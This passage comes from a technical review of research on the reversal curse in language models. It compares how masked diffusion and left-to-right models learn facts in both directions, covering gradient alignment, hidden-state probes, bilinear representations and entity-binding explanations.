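Jeon and colleagues conclude from the rising probabilities that attention correlation and gradient alignment improve reverse prediction. In the large models, however, they observed only that all three occur together. They changed the position encoding in the one-layer experiments and saw transfer change with it, but they did not intervene this way in LLaDA or Dream.

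Without control pairs, the positive cosines could partly reflect a general preference for parents' names or the copying of surnames. However, the first version reports that LLaDA ranked the correct token near the top on reverse queries. This is better evidence of transfer than a rise in the correct token's probability alone, because a general preference for parents' names would also make the wrong parents' names more probable.

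Jeon and colleagues also did not run the gradient test on the left-to-right models. Llama's poor reverse accuracy suggests that its forward steps help the reverse query very little, but nobody has shown that its cosine is lower than LLaDA's. If Llama's cosine on swapped-target queries were also clearly positive, the cosine's sign could not explain why the masked models do better.

LLaDA reverses about half of the parent–child facts and fails on the rest, which would allow a more demanding test. If gradient alignment causes the transfer, facts with higher inner products during training should show larger improvements in their reverse answers. Jeon and colleagues do not report this comparison. With 250 facts, a chance correlation would typically be about 0.06 in size, so a modest true correlation of 0.2 would be detectable. A TracIn-style sum of inner products over the checkpoints would suit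 this test better than an average cosine.

In a crude version of this comparison, using only the two masked models, Dream had the weaker gradient alignment but reversed the facts better. After parent-to-child training, its reverse accuracy was 81% of its forward accuracy, compared with 63% for LLaDA. After child-to-parent training, the figures were 65% and 50%. This is the opposite of what the gradient plots alone would suggest, but two models are far too few to settle anything, and their cosines may have different baselines.

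Researchers could also train LLaDA with plain gradient descent and remove from each forward step the part that points along the reverse gradient. To first order, such a step leaves the reverse loss unchanged. If the reverse answers still improved over a full run, the transfer would have to come from curvature or from training on other facts, which the cosine for a single fact doesn't measure.

### Reversals that masked diffusion models still miss

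Even LLaDA fails on about half of the reversed parent–child facts. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied these remaining failures. Its main finding is that the reversal curse persists in LLaDA and Dream. Its experiments include no left-to-right model, although Jeon and colleagues cite it as evidence that masked diffusion models have a much weaker reversal curse than left-to-right models.

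He and colleagues trained LLaDA's base model in two stages on 1,513 parent–child pairs. In the first, it spent three epochs restoring randomly masked tokens in statements such as "A's parent is B", where A is the child. In the second, it spent 50 epochs answering questions about the same facts, with the question always visible and only the answer masked. After training on "A's parent is whom?", it gave these results:

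| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.00 |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.45 |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.92 |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.73 |

The 46.73% is close to the 43.7% that Jeon and colleagues found with the corresponding wording. But the second row shows that the model also failed in the trained direction when the question was reworded. "Whose child is A?" has the same evidence and answer as the trained question, yet the model did worse on it than on one of the reverse questions. After training on "A is whose child?" instead, it answered only 6.15% of the "Who is A's parent?" questions correctly. Much of the drop on reverse questions may therefore come from unfamiliar wording. Jeon and colleagues measured gradients with one wording for each direction, so their comparison would also benefit from a paraphrase in the trained direction.

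Facts about companies and their chief executives separate the two problems better. After training on "A's ceo is whom?", LLaDA answered 83.74% of the questions correctly in the trained form and 77.78% in a new form that still asked for the executive. When asked for the company, it scored 0.35% with one wording and 0.29% with another. Reverse accuracy stayed below 0.4% with all four training questions. This failure is as severe as the reversal curse in left-to-right models, even though LLaDA is a masked diffusion model.

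He and colleagues attribute the collapse to an imbalance in the data. Another possible explanation is that their second training stage makes the model practise only one kind of answer. A model that has spent 50 epochs answering with executives' names may keep doing so when asked for a company. Two of the parent–child errors fit this explanation. Asked for Manny De La Garza's child, LLaDA answered with De La Garza's own name, and asked for Johnny Depp's child, it answered "Betty Sue Palmer". He and colleagues describe Palmer as unrelated, but she was Depp's mother. In both cases the model gave a parent's name, as the second stage had trained it to do.

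This cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaDA scored 46.73% on one form of the reversed parent–child question after the same training. The pairs are real people, and He and colleagues report no accuracy from before training, so some of that success may come from pretraining.

In other errors, the model gets the name partly right, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". He et al. attribute 26.97% of errors to fragmentation of this sort, and argue that masking tokens separately teaches the model to treat a name as separate pieces. In some of these cases, the model may have learned the fact but be unable to spell the name, and exact-match accuracy counts the answer as a complete failure. However, their definition of fragmentation covers any answer with only some of the correct name's tokens, so it would also include a surname copied from the question.

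Dream also did much worse on reverse questions, scoring 78.06% on forward questions and 21.28% on reverse ones, which is 27% of its forward score. LLaDA's ratio was also 27% on "Whose parent is B?", the form that He and colleagues use as their example of reverse inference. This comparison shows no sign that Dream's left-to-right origins made it worse at reversal.

Their remedy masks whole names at once, adds reversed statements for 200 of the pairs, and trains the model to fill in the inverse relation for another sample of 200. It raised LLaDA's accuracy on "Who is B's child?" from 46.73% to 49.83% and Dream's reverse accuracy from 21.28% to 23.73%. The best reverse score on the company facts rose to only 3.48%. The 200 pairs with reversed statements make up 13% of the parent–child dataset. If the test includes them, learning only those reversals would raise LLaDA's score by about 7 points,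 more than twice the actual gain. The improvement could then have occurred without any transfer to facts the model saw in only one order.

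## Tests of whether the two directions share an internal representation

A model that answers questions about a fact in both orders may have stored the fact once, in a form that works both ways, or it may have stored separate links from A to B and from B to A. Its accuracy could be the same in either case, so Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the hidden states of models that had learned to reverse facts. They concluded that these models store the two directions separately. This seems to contradict the positive gradient cosines in LLaDA, but the two studies compared different pairs of queries.

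### Reversal accuracy with masked training

Earlier work had shown that the training objective matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks. They trained it on Berglund and colleagues' invented people, with names before descriptions. When prompted with a description, the 2-billion-parameter version gave the right name 88% of the time after blank-filling and never after next-token training. The model and data were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the gap.

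Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary next-token training with two masking methods. One was masked language modelling, in which a model such as BERT restores hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The other kept the left-to-right model but put a masked copy of each sentence before the full one. For example, "BLANK's child is Bob" comes before "Alice's child is Bob", so the model learns to predict "Alice" with "Bob" already in view. At test time it gets only the reverse prompt.

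They used four benchmarks:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 arbitrary entities and 20 relations, and each fact is three tokens long. Small models learned it from scratch.
- Nonsense Entities has 100 comparisons between invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity uses Berglund and colleagues' invented people.
- Semantic Structure is Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names.

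For the last three, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) with masked language modelling and Gemma-3 4B with the left-to-right methods. Each tested fact appeared in only one order, but many other facts appeared in both, so the models had a chance to learn that relations have inverses.

Next-token training left reverse accuracy near zero. The table shows the two masking methods' results on three benchmarks and the results of a variant described below.

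| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with masked copy | First entity never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT and Gemma differ in size, architecture and pretraining as well as in masking method, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of masking.

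### Training without predicting the source

Coda-Forno and colleagues call the entity that comes first in the trained order the source, such as Alice in "Alice's child is Bob". In the variant in the last column, they still masked the relation and the other entity but never the source. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three benchmarks.

The one-layer model predicts this result because the reverse query depends on the storage-matrix entry $Y(\text{Alice}, \text{Bob})$, which grows only when the model is trained to predict "Alice" with "Bob" in the context.

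However, the variant removes both practice at linking Bob to Alice and practice at producing the source names at all. Another of their experiments suggests that the second could matter a great deal. When they never masked B during training, accuracy on the forward question, "A > BLANK", was again 0%, although B had been visible in every training example. A fairer test of the link would mask Alice's name only in sentences that do not mention Bob, so that the model practises producing the name without practising the link.

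They also varied which parts of the Simple Reversal facts were masked. With the masked-copy method, the model got some reversals right as long as the source was masked at least some of the time. With masked language modelling, masking the source alone was unreliable, and reversals worked consistently only when both entities were masked. This supports Jeon and colleagues' objection that training on "BLANK is B" does not automatically carry over to "B is BLANK".

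The result also complicates the idea that a model stores the two directions as separate entries. If the link from A to B were fully independent of the link from B to A, practice at predicting B should not help a model predict A. Predicting both entities may simply have improved the model's representations of all the entities, but the experiment does not test this.

### Hidden states at the answer position

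A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer computes at one position in the text. Coda-Forno and colleagues took hidden states from the feed-forward layers at the position where the model has to supply the answer. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the state for "A > BLANK", where the answer is B, and the state for "B < BLANK", where the answer is A, and averaged it over 20 facts.

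The researchers reasoned that if a model had one representation for both directions, the forward and reverse states of a fact would be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts. Instead, the reverse state was far from the forward one under both masking methods. In the masked language models, it was about as far from the forward state as the state of an unrelated fact was.

Two distant states could still be related by a consistent step. For example, in some word embeddings the step from "man" to "king" is similar to the step from "woman" to "queen". To look for a similar "reversal step", the researchers subtracted each fact's reverse state from its forward state. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish these difference vectors from differences between the states of two separate facts.

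For the masked-copy models, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked language models, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude from these results and the distances that both kinds of model store the two directions as distinct entries.

The two tests give conflicting results about how the models organise these entries. Measured by distance, the masked-copy models group facts by source more strongly, but the researchers attribute the stronger grouping in the classifier results to masked language modelling. The claim that neither kind of model treats a reversal as special has more support than either account of the grouping.

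The paper states that its classifier detects only linear structure, so the models could still connect the two directions through a systematic nonlinear mapping. It also notes that a fact and its reversal need not have identical representations, because people can use the two sentences differently.

There is a further limitation. The two states have to produce different answers, so they should differ near the output however the model stores the fact. Suppose Alice's vector is $(1,0)$, Bob's is $(0,1)$, and the model's only adjustable parameter is a number $s$ in the matrix

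$$M = s\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying Alice's vector by $M$ gives $(0,s)$, which points to Bob, and multiplying Bob's vector by $M$ gives $(s,0)$, which points to Alice. These two outputs are perpendicular, so their cosine distance is 1. Their difference depends on this couple's vectors, so if other couples have unrelated vectors, a linear classifier will find no pattern common to all reversals. Both tests would suggest that the model stores the fact separately for each direction, but it stores only the number $s$. Raising $s$ improves both answers, so the gradient cosine between the two queries is 1.

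### A relation that one matrix stores in both directions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found a structure of this kind in left-to-right models with 206 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on 1,000 synthetic families. Half the families had facts for all eight relations, and the other half lacked the "mother" and "father" facts, which the models had to infer. The models failed with little weight decay, but with more, some runs reached near-perfect accuracy while others still failed on the same data.

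Kim and colleagues then tested several ways in which the hidden states of two names might encode their relation. One test looked for a constant offset between the names, much like the "reversal step" above. Another, called a bilinear probe, fitted a matrix $M_r$ for each relation $r$ and scored a pair of names by

$$f_r(s,o) = s^{\top}M_r\,o,$$

where $s$ and $o$ are the two names' hidden states. In a successful model, the bilinear probe was more than 95% accurate in the middle layers, while the offset test stayed near or below the chance level of one third. In an unsuccessful model, every probe did poorly.

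A bilinear relation can work in both directions because $s^{\top}M_r\,o = o^{\top}M_r^{\top}s$. Transposing $M_r$ gives the inverse relation. In the successful model, the transposed matrix for "husband" identified wives. A test based on differences between states could easily miss such a relation, and Coda-Forno and colleagues did not try a bilinear probe.

Kim and colleagues also trained each model on a single changed fact, a woman's new husband, and checked whether related answers changed too, including the reverse fact that she was the new husband's wife. Models that had overcome the reversal curse usually updated the related facts, but the others almost never did. This is the closest existing test of whether a training step from A to B improves the answer from B to A.

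However, their score combines the reverse fact with changes to parent–child facts, so it does not measure reversal alone. The edited families had also appeared in training with both "husband" and "wife" facts. Kim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether large pretrained models have similar structures.

### Entities that change roles

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) traces the reversal curse to how models represent entities. When a model reads "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", its lower layers combine the tokens "Tom" and "Smith" into a representation of one person, and its upper layers form a representation of Mary Stone to predict her name. In the reverse query, Mary Stone is the subject and Tom Smith is the answer. If the model represents Mary Stone differently as a subject and as an answer, what it learned about her in one role may not be available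 in the other.

Wang and Sun call this "inconsistency". They treat it as a case of the binding problem, the question in cognitive science of how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single concept.

Wang and Sun first replaced names with a separate embedding for each entity. They trained ordinary GPT-2-style transformers on six pairs of inverse relations, showing facts about one set of entities in both orders and facts about another set in one randomly chosen order. They scored the missing order by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, although these scores slightly overstate performance because they come from the checkpoints that did best on the test questions. When each entity instead had a two-token name, with each token shared by ten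 entities, the models got 0.0% of reversals right.

The first result conflicts with the experiments of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, whose left-to-right models stayed at chance even though each entity was a single token. Scale may explain the difference, though neither study isolates its effect. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained their main model on 140 pairs in both orders, while Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities for learning the inverse rules and trained for 3 million steps. The theorem that the reverse probability stays at chance does not rule out Wang and Sun's result, because it assumes that training changes each entry of the storage matrix independently.

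Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation instead of the next token, to make entity representations consistent. A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A second module takes the subject and relation and predicts the answer's vector. The training loss is lower when the prediction is closer to the correct entity's vector than to the vectors of other entities in the batch. The same recognition module encodes an entity whether it is the subject or the answer, so the two roles share a representation.

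With one layer in each module, this model scored 0.864 on reversals, averaged over three runs. With three recognition layers and 18 layers in the second module, it scored 0.230. The architecture also makes the task easier by letting the model choose among ready-made entity vectors instead of spelling out a name. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the design helps, but it does not isolate consistent representations as the cause.

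Wang and Sun attribute the decline in deeper models to entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another. Suppose a layer turns the activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ into representations $a$ and $b$ of two entities, using the same weight matrix. One gradient step on their combined loss $L$ changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

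The first term is the change that would improve $a$, and the second is interference from $b$. If $\alpha = (1,1,0)$ and $\beta = (0,1,1)$, then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 = 2$ and $\alpha\cdot\beta = 1$, so the gradient for $b$ has half the weight of the gradient for $a$. People with similar names are likely to have overlapping activations.

This interference also affects the gradient cosine. For the shared matrix, the gradient inner product of two facts about these entities is $\alpha\cdot\beta$ times the inner product of the gradients for $a$ and $b$. Two unrelated facts can therefore have a positive cosine if their names overlap. Control pairs measure this kind of similarity.

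Some deeper JEPA models scored close to zero when 20 entities, instead of ten, shared each name token. Replacing the recognition module's ordinary layers with a memory layer, which keeps the representations of different names apart, greatly improved the scores. Standard transformers still failed with memory layers, so separating the entities was not enough without the JEPA design.

Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solution requires knowing in advance where the entity representations are, and that the memory layer assumes each name refers to one entity. They also argue that masking and reversed training data avoid the problem rather than solve it, because the model still does not store both directions as one piece of knowledge. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results are consistent with this argument.

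### Sharing across positions and across directions

In both of Jeon and colleagues' queries, Bob is given and the answer is Alice, so both use $Y(\text{Alice}, \text{Bob})$. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare the equivalent of "Alice's child is BLANK" with "Bob's parent is BLANK". The first uses $Y(\text{Bob}, \text{Alice})$, which is in a different column from $Y(\text{Alice}, \text{Bob})$.

In the one-layer gradient formula, suppose the storage matrix starts at zero and all the attention goes to the visible name. The gradients for this matrix then have a cosine of 1 between Jeon and colleagues' two queries and 0 between Coda-Forno and colleagues' two queries. The model can therefore reuse its link from Bob to Alice perfectly across positions while storing the link from Alice to Bob elsewhere.

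Masked training fills both entries from the same sentence, because it sometimes masks "Alice" and sometimes "Bob". The one-layer account therefore predicts two distinct entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded. A high cosine between Jeon and colleagues' queries does not show that the two directions form one record. Coda-Forno and colleagues' distances do not show that a model fails to reuse knowledge across positions, because testing that would require comparing the states for "BLANK > B" and "B < BLANK", which both have the answer A.

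Training can also link two entries that are stored separately. In Ma and colleagues' one-layer model, for example, adding identity sentences makes training fill the separate block for the reverse links too. Comparing hidden states would not reveal this connection during training, but a gradient cosine for queries with swapped targets might.

The studies also differ in position encoding. BERT uses absolute position embeddings, which change the content each token carries according to its place in the sentence. When Jeon and colleagues varied the encoding in their one-layer masked model, reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences was 11.5% with learned absolute embeddings, 43.1% with RoPE and 99.8% with ALiBi, a relative position encoding that lowers the attention scores of more distant tokens.

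BERT-Large nevertheless reversed 86.4% of the celebrity facts, which shows that a deep model can learn to reverse facts without a relative position encoding. This does not refute the one-layer result, because BERT has many more layers, was extensively pretrained, and in this experiment could learn from other facts that appeared in both orders.

Calderon and colleagues seem to disagree with the two-entry account more directly. When models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. They conclude that models know the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in reverse. However, when the list includes Alice, a model can check whether her child is Bob using only the forward link, so it could recognise the answer without a usable link from Bob to Alice.

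Prompts that put the names in the wrong roles pose a more serious difficulty for the one-layer account. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", Coda-Forno and colleagues gave their successful models "glon are more dangerous than BLANK", and the models never answered "femp". This prompt contains the same tokens as "BLANK are more dangerous than glon", for which "femp" is correct. In a one-layer model with a relative position encoding, only the attention weights can differ between the two prompts, so "glon" would tend to support "femp" in both. The trained models must use word order in a way that the one-layer account leaves out. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain when reusing a link leads to over-reversal.
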